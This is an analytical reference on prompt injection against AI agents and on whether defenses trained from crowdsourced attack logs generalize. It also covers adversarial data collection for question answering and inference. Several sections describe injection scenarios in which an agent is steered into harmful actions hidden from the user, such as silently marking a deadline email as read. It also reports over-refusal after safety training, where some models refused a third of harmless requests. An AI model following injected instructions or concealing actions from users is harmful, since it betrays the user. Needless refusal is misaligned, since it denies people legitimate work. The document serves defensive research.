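# Whether crowdsourced attacks on AI agents yield defenses that generalize

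## What attack games record and what it means for a defense to generalize

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things for a user, such as read email, run code or operate a web page. Its actions depend on text written by the company that built it, by the user, and by strangers whose emails and web pages it opens. The model receives all this text as a single stream, with no reliable marker to show whose instructions it should follow.

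Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the agent, as when a customer persuades a shop's assistant to ignore the shop's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in data that the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, and a message from a stranger asks any program that reads it to finish with a recipe for lentil soup. If the summary ends with a recipe, the injection worked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect injection "agent hijacking", and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives stealing the user's data and running malicious code as examples of attackers' goals.

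Since 2023, companies, universities and government institutes have run public games in which people attack language models for points or money, and in the recent games the targets are agents. Each game produces an attack log, which records every attempt, who made it, how the model responded and whether the attempt was judged successful. A developer who trains a defense on such a log needs to know whether the defense also stops attacks that the log does not contain.

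A developer can put the defense in three places. The first is the agent's training, where the developer shows the model logged attacks and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. The second is a detector, a separate classifier that screens text for injections before the agent sees it. The developer can take examples of attacks from the log but has to find most of the harmless examples elsewhere. The third is the design of the system around the model, which can limit what untrusted text is able to trigger. For example, the agent might have to settle its list of actions before it opens any email, or the software might ask the user before every payment. The developer can't use the log to train a design rule like these, but can use it to test one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls for more such design limits, because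 some attacks in the competition it describes worked almost unchanged across many scenarios and several families of models.

### From fooled classifiers to hijacked agents

Crowdsourcing attacks on models predates AI agents. Around 2019, researchers at Facebook began using adversarial data collection, in which people interact with a model and write examples meant to make it fail. In ordinary collection, people write examples for the same task without a model to fool. In Build It Break It Fix It (2019), crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe, about 1,000 in each of three rounds. A round is one cycle of collecting attacks, retraining the model on them and opening the new model to attack. Adversarial NLI (2020) applied the same procedure to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text supports or contradicts another, and gathered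 about 163,000 training examples in three rounds. Dynabench (2021) put the procedure on a public website, starting with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

Then came the prompt games, in which players attack a general-purpose model through its instructions.

- HackAPrompt (2023): players tried to make one of three models print a set phrase, and sent in more than 600,000 prompts.
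- Tensor Trust (2023): players guarded a pretend bank account with a written prompt and broke into other players' accounts. The first published dataset held more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defensive prompts.
- Gandalf, from the security company Lakera: players coax a password out of a model that has orders to keep it. Lakera's researchers released 279,000 attacks in 2025.
- LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft helped to organize: 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an email assistant send a message its user never asked for, in 208,095 distinct submissions.
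- The competitions of the security company Gray Swan, on a public platform named the Arena, where the targets are agents with many kinds of tools.

Gandalf players try to make the model say something, while players of LLMail-Inject and Gray Swan's agent scenarios mostly try to make it take an action. A program can often check whether the action happened, without anyone having to judge text. This makes the labels better, although those in the next two logs still need careful interpretation.

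### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

This challenge ran on the Arena from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and produced the larger of the two main agent logs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Almost 2,000 people took part, and about 62,000 attacks succeeded.

The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a role for the agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success. Attackers tried to make the agent leak confidential information, adopt an objective that violated its safety rules, produce prohibited content, or take a prohibited action. They could attack directly or indirectly. The organizers released new scenarios in four weekly waves and hid the models' names. An automated judge first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and experts at the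 UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals. Players did not face models retrained on the previous week's attacks, so the waves were not rounds in the sense used here.

Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 to 161 people, with prizes for the number of breaks, for speed and for being first to break a given model in a given scenario. Such rules affect which attacks get recorded. The five leaders each finished with 924 distinct breaks, and only speed separated them. Since 924 is 44 times 21, they had probably broken every model in every scenario open to them, which would have left them little reason to look for a different way to break the same scenario.

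Every model failed many times in every scenario. Gray Swan's success rates, calculated as breaks divided by chats, range from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a much higher overall rate of 12.7% (5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones), although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The paper divides by "user sessions", and a 12.7% rate with 62,000 successes implies about 490,000 sessions, so a session can hardly be the same thing as a chat. Both numbers may be right. An attack success rate is successful attacks divided by attempts, so it means very little unless readers know what the organizers counted as an attempt.

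### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large agent competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, dropped direct attacks. It offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 people, who attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email, shopping or home controls, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

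Each scenario fixed a harmless user task, one place where the attacker could write, and a harmful action close to what the agent was already doing. In one, the agent sorts email, and the attacker, who controls a single marketing message, wants it to mark an urgent deadline notice as read and omit the notice from its summary. Players saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adjust over several turns with the same agent.

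Two judges decided which attacks counted as successful. The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on all of them. One criterion was always concealment, which required that the reply give the user no sign of the injection or the harmful action. The reasoning was that users mostly read the final reply and skip the long record of tool calls. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven only the tool judge, and two only the prompt judge. The organizers chose the threshold of 7 based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

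After removal of exact duplicates the log holds 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. A chat is one try at an attack, with the agent's response but no verdict. A submission is a chat that the player, having read the response, chose to send to the judges. Success comes to 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. By model, per chat, the rates run from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (These exclude four scenarios from a trial wave.)

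Three quarters of the chats in such a log have no verdict, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train on it. Most of them presumably failed, since the player saw the response and did not submit it, but that assumption is a weak label for 200,000 examples.

The other, worse consequence is that an attack counts as a failure if the agent did the harmful thing but then told the user about it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tool judge found the harmful action about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those cases also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions also satisfied the prompt judge. So roughly half of Gemini's harmful actions and three quarters of Opus's are logged as failed attacks. A developer who uses the final verdict as the training label will train the defense to treat these attacks as safe to ignore. If the log records the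 tool judge's verdict separately, that verdict is the better label for most purposes.

A low success rate per attempt can also still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The actual attempts were not independent, however. Players made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, which implies about 60 successes. If those successes had been spread at random over the 37 scored scenarios, they would have hit about 30 of them, but they hit only 13. The model held in the other 24, at least against these players. The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken at least once therefore measure different things, and it is worth asking for both when judging a defense.

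### Later editions and newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model from Reflection AI, lists editions in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week through November 2 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The results do not seem to be public as of early December.

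Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That rate is measured after 15 attempts, so comparing it with the 0.5% per chat for the older Opus 4.5 doesn't show that the models got worse.

As models improve, the group of people who can attack them changes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The top player in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for attacking models. With fewer attackers, it may be harder to find people to test a defense who did not help build its training data.

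*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes the Security Arena competition of March and April 2026, in which participants submitted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones. All of them ran on the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The organizers set aside 10 scenarios for development and a separate 21 for evaluation.

### Six meanings of "generalizes"

A claim that a defense generalizes is incomplete unless it specifies what was new in the test. The rest of this reference distinguishes six cases.

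| What is new in the test | What may still match the training log |
|---|---|
| New attacks from the same game | Players, scenarios, models and period |
| A later round | The game and its task, and often the players, who have had time to learn |
| New attackers | Scenarios and models, but none of the people |
| A new scenario | Players and models, while the agent's task, tools or injection point differ |
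| A new model | Players and scenarios, while the attacks target a model absent from the log |
| Attackers who adapt to the defense | Possibly everything else, but they see how the defense responds and revise |

The rows are not strictly ordered. A defense may work in a new scenario but fail against one inventive new attacker in an old scenario. A good test often changes two things at once.

The simplest way to test whether a defense generalizes is to try it on new attacks from the same game, which takes only a random split of the log. This test is also the easiest to pass, because players reuse attacks that work. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena removed an attack as a duplicate only if it exactly matched another for the same model and scenario, so an attack with one word changed stayed in. A random split will therefore put some attacks in the training set and their near-copies in the test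 set.

Because attacks repeat, the size of a log is also a poor guide to what a defense will learn from it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment by researchers in Waterloo, Zhejiang and Stockholm who used attack programs in place of a crowd. One program found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack that were new to them. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. The test was small, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already succeeded on them, but the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to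 the programs' tendency to keep rewording a trick once they find it. Human players also have an incentive to reword successful attacks when a prize depends on the number of breaks.

The attack methods that work can change with the scenario. In the Arena, only one strategy was among the three most successful for tool-using agents, coding agents and screen-operating agents alike, so a defense built from attacks on email assistants may include few examples of what works on a coding agent. An attack transfers when it is found on one model or scenario and also succeeds on another. In the Arena, attacks that had beaten the most robust models often beat the weaker ones, but the reverse was rare.

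Most published defenses have trouble with the last row of the table. The usual test is replay, which means running attacks from an old log or a fixed list against the new defense. Replay cannot show how the defense performs against someone who studies it and looks for a way around it. A developer can test that only with fresh attackers, meaning people or programs that attack the trained defense itself and adapt to its responses.

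Reflection AI ran both kinds of test on its model Beam. One fixed message, planted in email and other tool outputs, succeeded in 3.1% of episodes in one test suite and 3.6% in another. Adding a short policy to the agent's prompt, telling it to treat such content as data, cut these rates to 0.3% and zero. Abdulhamid and colleagues note that this measures resistance to a single attack. Gray Swan then ran its automated attacker, Shade, against the model, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working injection in most scenarios. These scenarios differed from those in the fixed test, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the experiment that Zorz describes showed a similar pattern. Its best defense let through less than half a percent of off-the-shelf injections on average, while attackers who kept rewriting their injections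 for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

These tests mean little unless harmless inputs still pass, because a detector that flags every email stops every attack, and so does an agent that quits whenever a web page looks odd. The relevant measure for a detector is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. For an agent, it is the share of ordinary tasks it still finishes, with and without an attack present. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge also measured how often models refused harmless requests and paid players to find such refusals, so a log may already hold some of this evidence. Reflection's tables show that models with similar attack success rates can differ greatly in how many ordinary tasks they finish. In its second test suite, attacks succeeded in 3.6% of episodes against Beam and 4.6% against Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from Nvidia. With no attack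 present, Beam finished 83.3% of the users' tasks and Nemotron finished 21.7%.

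## Whether to collect attacks or ordinary examples

A developer can spend a training data budget on attacks or on ordinary examples of the task. The argument for attacks is that they expose what a model lacks, while it learns little from another example it already handles. Researchers tested this idea on question answering years before the agent competitions began. In their version, a model reads a short passage and a question, then picks out the words in the passage that answer the question.

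### An early positive result

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions that a model would get wrong. A worker read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer shared too few words with the highlighted one, the question entered the dataset. Otherwise the researchers discarded it and the worker tried again. They did this with three models of increasing strength (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa) and collected 10,000 training questions against each.

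They then trained new copies of the models on each set and, for comparison, on 10,000 questions from SQuAD, a standard dataset whose writers had no model to fool. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by how much its answers overlapped with the right ones. On unseen SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 82.8 when trained on SQuAD and only slightly lower, 80.0, when trained on questions that had fooled BiDAF. On questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself, training on the BiDAF set instead of SQuAD raised the score from 22.1 to 39.9. It also raised the score from 62.8 to 66.9 on Natural Questions, another dataset collected without a model to fool.

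RoBERTa's score on SQuAD fell further when the workers writing its training questions had to beat a stronger model. It fell to 75.1 with questions that had fooled BERT and to 72.1 with questions that had fooled RoBERTa. This is a bad sign for agent games, whose targets keep getting stronger. Bartolo and colleagues suspect that the questions became less like those people ordinarily ask. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 SQuAD questions but for only 8 of the questions that fooled BiDAF.

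Bad questions probably contributed too. When three other people tried each test question, at least one found the expected answer for 88% of the BiDAF set but only 83% of the RoBERTa set. Any model can fail a question that has no clear answer, so keeping only the questions a model fails also keeps the workers' mistakes.

Some of the differences from SQuAD may not be due to the presence of a model, though, because different people wrote the SQuAD questions years earlier.

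### The randomized experiment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that doubt by assigning workers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a somewhat stronger model, and a third wrote ordinary questions without a model. The three groups, 741 people in total, wrote questions about the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Every worker earned 75 cents for five questions about a passage. Workers in the two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so fooling it five times doubled their pay. The work took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

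The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how the questions came about. Suppose that two of the five questions about some passage had fooled BERT. From that passage they took:

- the two questions that fooled BERT, for the first set;
- two of the adversarial group's questions, chosen at random whether or not they had fooled BERT, for the second;
- two of the ordinary group's questions, chosen at random, for the third.

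The researchers repeated this for every passage with at least one fooling question, which gave three sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same passages in the same proportions. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three more sets of about 14,600 each. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times to average out random variation.

They first tested the models on the adversarial questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected. Models trained on questions that had fooled a model usually did better than those trained on ordinary questions. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT did better on all three test sets than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions. According to the paper's table, the advantage was 6.3 to 10.2 points of exact match, the percentage of answers that agree with the reference word for word. The paper's text gives 6.2 to 9.3 points, but the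 table shows that range for models that also trained on an older dataset. ELECTRA did not clearly benefit from training on questions written to fool ELECTRA. BERT did worse on the test set written against BiDAF when it was trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when it was trained on ordinary ones.

The second test used 12 outside datasets, with material ranging from biomedical papers to news and trivia, and here the result reversed. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training questions on 9 of the 12, and by more than 10 points of exact match on 6 of them. On the biomedical questions it scored 35.1 after ordinary training and 23.5 after training on fooling questions. The other two models showed the same tendency less strongly. Averaging the paper's exact-match scores over the 12 datasets, for the sets collected against BERT, gives the following:

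| Model trained | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same workers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

The clearest exception among the 12 was DROP, a dataset that requires a lot of numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it after training on the adversarial group's random questions, against 24.4 after ordinary training. But the people who wrote DROP's questions were also trying to fool a model, BiDAF. Training on questions written to fool one model therefore helped with questions written to fool another, but not with questions that people wrote for other reasons.

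### Trying to fool the model versus succeeding

The middle column of the table may matter most to someone who holds an attack log. The same workers, under the same incentive, wrote the questions in the first two columns. The first column keeps only their successes, while the middle column is a random sample of everything they wrote. The first column gives the worst result for every model, and random sampling closed between two thirds and four fifths of the gap between it and ordinary data.

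Even on the three adversarial test sets from Bartolo and colleagues, the random questions did better than the filtered set in eight of nine comparisons across the three models, usually by a small margin. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

Part of the explanation is which questions people wrote. Of the 1,130 questions in each validation set, 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random set from the group attacking BERT, and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Workers had presumably noticed that BERT was good at dates, so the bonus gave them a reason to ask about something else. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then roughly halved the number of "when" questions, so a model trained on them sees few questions of a very common type. The bonus may also have pushed workers toward numerical reasoning. In samples of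 100, 18 random questions required it, compared with 7 ordinary ones, but these samples are small and the ELECTRA groups showed no such difference.

A few workers even ignored the instruction not to ask about the text itself. One asked for the number that is "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, so that they have less freedom to write whatever fools the model fastest.

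Success is also partly luck. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, the new copy correctly answered 19.7% of the questions that the original had answered incorrectly. For those questions, success had depended on which copy of the model they were tested on. Agents are similarly unpredictable. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful injections against the same models, many failed the second time, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

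Filtering has had a mixed record more generally. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of modifying training data and found that adding data improved both accuracy on unfamiliar material and resistance to adversarial changes. Filtering had earlier improved accuracy on unfamiliar material in natural language inference, but it lowered accuracy in question answering.

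### Mixing the two

A developer can use both kinds of data. When Bartolo and colleagues added their adversarial questions to the whole SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions, the loss on ordinary questions disappeared. RoBERTa scored 86.5 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD plus the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, and 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. On new adversarial questions of the same type, the mixture raised its score from 26.7 to 45.9, above the 41.0 it reached when trained on the adversarial questions alone.

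Kaushik and colleagues mixed at a ratio of about two to one, adding each set of 11,300 questions to the 23,100 ordinary examples on which they had trained the original BERT. The loss shrank but did not vanish. Averaged over the 12 outside datasets, BERT scored 29.3 with fooling questions added, 33.6 with random questions from the same workers and 35.4 with new ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 42.2, 47.0 and 47.7. (For ELECTRA, eleven of the twelve scores with fooling questions added match BERT's to within 0.1 point, which looks like a copying error, so that part of the comparison is unusable.)

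RoBERTa trained on the 23,100 older examples alone averaged 46.6 on the outside datasets. Adding the fooling questions therefore lowered its average, while adding an equal number of unfiltered questions from the same people raised it slightly. The unfiltered mixture also kept almost all of the benefit on the adversarial test sets. It beat the mixture with ordinary questions by 7 to 9 points there and scored less than one point below it on the outside datasets.

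These results are for small training sets. In a longer experiment, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) found that training on ordinary data worked better for the first four rounds, but training on adversarial data worked better in the long run.

BERT and RoBERTa are also tiny by current standards, and they answer questions, whereas an agent follows instructions. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, studied something closer to the security problem: jailbreaks, which are prompts that use tactics such as role-play to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks from Llama 3 8B and kept the 2,388 prompts that worked at least once but not every time. Then they trained the model to give one of its own safe responses, using either the half of the prompts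 that had worked most often or a random half. In a second version, they alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, which had the same role-play and framing but an innocent request. Attack success in the table is the share of test prompts that got a harmful answer, with one response per prompt.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Attack success | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
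|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random, with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

A model trained on jailbreaks alone refused almost anything that resembled one, along with a third of plainly harmless requests. Training on the same number of plain harmless prompts had no such effect, so the jailbreaks caused the over-refusal. Adding harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks reversed much of it but raised attack success by 3 to 5 points. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, with worse over-refusal.

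Gupta and colleagues argue that look-alikes help more than plain harmless prompts would, because look-alikes are the prompts the model gets wrong. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it because they didn't test a mixture of jailbreaks and plain prompts.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) instead recommends leaving general harmless data out of safety training. It tested mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% harmless data, and attack success was higher with every mixture than without the data. Mixing also raised attack success in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, so the measurements do not really conflict. But the recommendation is based on a comparison of attack success alone, without refusals of harmless requests.

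### What this means for a game log

The results on question answering suggest keeping the failed attempts. Only about 3% of the attempts in each of Gray Swan's two large logs succeeded, so dropping the failures would discard nearly all of the data. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues selected from their log keeps only successes, up to nine for each model in each scenario and 2,679 in total. That is sensible for a test, but as a training set the benchmark would resemble the questions that fooled BERT, which were the weakest option on outside material.

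"Failed" can also mean several things. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the email game, recorded how far each attempt got. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the detector missed it and the model then sent the right message to the right address. About 3,000 of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase succeeded. In another 21,400, the model sent exactly the message the attacker wanted, but a detector had flagged the email. The game counts these as failures, but for anyone training the model itself they are successful attacks, and they outnumber the official successes by about seven to one.

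Most of the other failures are usable too. In the first phase, 25,323 distinct emails got the model to call its email tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model as an annotator, and it labeled another 104,583 as failed attacks, so keeping these makes the collection about five times as large. But it also labeled 9,452 as containing no attack and 23,911 as unclear. Players sometimes send innocent text to see how a defense reacts, and a detector trained to flag such text would learn to flag ordinary email. Someone has to relabel the failures before training on them. The annotator seems good enough for a first pass, as a manual check of 200 labels found 198 correct.

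Failed attacks have another advantage for training the agent, because the log often contains a correct response to them. Gupta and colleagues used their model's own safe responses as training targets, and a game log contains such responses wherever the agent ignored an injection and finished the user's task. The developer should check what the agent did before training on its response, since the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena logged some harmful actions as failed attacks.

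It is less clear how far to favor the strongest attacks. In Gupta and colleagues' mixtures, the hardest jailbreaks led to lower attack success than a random half did, but also to more refusals of look-alikes. The experiment left out the 2,607 prompts that never worked in 64 tries, so it does not test complete failures. But almost a third of the prompts it kept worked less than 5% of the time, and a game that recorded only one attempt per prompt would have logged nearly all of those as failures.

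Ordinary data mostly has to come from outside the log. Random web text would be a poor choice for an email agent, because the hard cases are harmless emails that contain instructions, such as a request to forward a thread or send a report. These emails are common in office mail and are the natural counterpart of the harmless look-alikes, but a game gives players no reason to write them. Nobody has established the right ratio of ordinary to adversarial examples. The experiments described here used ratios of about nine to one, two to one, and one to one, on different tasks and with different amounts of data.

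### Where the analogy breaks down

People ask a question-answering system things they want to know, so the 12 outside datasets are a better guide to its value than questions written to trip it up. A security defense, however, faces people trying to beat it. That makes the adversarial test sets the more relevant half of Kaushik and colleagues' result and strengthens the case for collecting attacks. The loss on ordinary material still matters, but for a defense it means false positives and unfinished tasks.

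Even the favorable half of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The adversarial test reused questions written before the new models existed, so nobody had adapted the questions to those models. The best RoBERTa model in the randomized experiment also got only about 25% exactly right on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. An ordinary user might rarely ask such a question, but an attacker who finds an injection that works can send it to every agent that reads email.

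Mixing adversarial and ordinary data also has different effects in question answering and in defense. In question answering, the model should always try to give the right answer, so both kinds of data train the same behavior. That may be why mixing hurt RoBERTa's performance so little. A defense has to respond to attacks and harmless inputs in opposite ways. Training on more attacks makes a detector more likely to flag inputs and a model more likely to refuse them, while training on more harmless examples has the opposite effect. The developer therefore has to choose the proportions by measuring attack success and false positives together, on inputs as close as possible to what the agent will read.

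## How many rounds of attack to run

A developer who has trained a defense on one round of attacks has to decide whether to pay for another. Attackers facing a stronger model may find weaknesses the first round missed, or they may only produce stranger versions of the same attacks. Most of the evidence comes from language tasks with crowdworkers, but in 2026 researchers also reported experiments in which an attacking program and a defending model train against each other.

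### The first three-round experiments

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) began with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. Workers could earn up to five points and had two tries at each point. They averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 after one retraining and 1.6 after two. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the latest one.

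Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model. The researchers scored classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses offensive messages or flags harmless ones. On the third round's messages, the classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 59.9, compared with 13.7 for the one trained on ordinary messages. But on ordinary messages, the third round of adversarial data lowered the score from 85.3 to 83.7, while the third batch of ordinary data raised it from 85.8 to 88.0. The adversarially trained classifier was raising more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, 15% of what the original classifier flagged was harmless, compared with 29% after three rounds.

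Dinan and colleagues then changed the task for a fourth round. Workers saw part of a conversation and wrote the next message, which could be offensive purely because of what came before it. The average score went back up to 2.89, although the workers faced the best classifier so far. The paper's appendix reports that 76.8% of these messages got past both classifiers. With two tries per point, that would give a score of about 4.7, so one of the two figures is probably wrong, but both are well above the third round's. Three rounds had made the classifier harder to fool with single messages but had helped much less with messages in context.

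Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three larger rounds on natural language inference. In the first, 18.3% of the examples fooled the model and had a label that other people confirmed. The rate fell to 8.1% in the second round and was 8.6% in the third. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, for which the third-round rate was 6.9%. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The new data cannot fully explain these changes, because the researchers also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round and let workers try ten times instead of five.

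Their results also show how well one round prepares a model for the next. BERT was the target only in the first round, so nobody chose the later test examples because they fooled it. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 33.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
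| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

This model scored zero on the first test set because the set was built only from examples it got wrong. After training on the first two rounds of attacks, BERT's accuracy on the third rose to the level of guessing. Most of the improvement on each test came from training on data from the same round.

One reason is that the third round added news, fiction and other new material. The workers also changed their methods. In samples of 500 examples per round, numerical reasoning appeared in 38% of the first round's and 10% of the third's, according to the paper's table. (The text says 17%, but the table's average fits 10%.)

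### Twenty rounds

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* describes a much longer experiment. To make 20 rounds feasible, the researchers limited the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. Crowdworkers wrote some sentences that a paragraph definitely supported and others that it did not. One group wrote without a model, a second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a copy that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far.

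Each group had 104 to 121 members, and nobody could join more than one group. A group wrote 550 sentences a round, or 11,000 in total, and about 7,000 of them passed a check by other workers. Apart from a small validation set, all the sentences that passed became training data, whether or not they had fooled the model.

For the test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs. They wanted a broad and difficult set, and wrote it without interacting with a model. This makes the comparison with ordinary data fairer than it would be on a test made of examples that had fooled a model.

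Ordinary data gave the best accuracy after the first four rounds, but accuracy then leveled off, while it kept rising with the adversarial groups' data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on data written against the unchanging model scored between these two, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2% on the same test.

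An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and check it. The researchers still considered it better value, since accuracy with ordinary data had nearly stopped rising. They ended the experiment at 20 rounds because validation accuracy was leveling off with adversarial data too. By then, each paragraph had about 700 training examples, and the best model was still almost nine points below human accuracy. More rounds of the same kind would probably not have closed much of that gap.

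The researchers also compared the three collections directly, after cutting them to the same number of examples.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Words per sentence | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that never sees the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
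| Sentences made almost wholly of the paragraph's words: share it supports | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The counts of words and word pairs are weak evidence of variety. Sentences in the updated-model group were 20% longer, which by itself would produce more distinct pairs, yet the group had only 10% more. The similarity row, which compares each sentence with the one most like it, is better evidence. By that measure, the updated-model group repeated itself least. The group with a fixed target repeated itself slightly more than the group with no target, perhaps because a trick that works on an unchanging model keeps working.

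The last two rows measure artifacts, which are accidental cues in a sentence's wording that let a classifier do better than guessing at whether the paragraph supports the sentence, without seeing the paragraph. The adversarial data had fewer of these cues. Updating the model did not change the classifier's accuracy, so for this artifact the benefit came from having a model to fool, whether or not it was updated.

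The updated-model data had a smaller advantage in one further test and almost none in another. When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the three collections, it reached 83.1% accuracy with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The order was the same as before, but the updated-model data led to only 16% fewer errors than ordinary data, so some of the original advantage was specific to RoBERTa. On HANS and MNLI, two inference datasets about other material, all three collections gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the model from before the experiment.

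### Comparing this with the one-round result

In the randomized study of question answering, a single round of adversarial data did worse than ordinary data on most outside datasets. Ordinary data also did better in the early rounds of the 20-round experiment.

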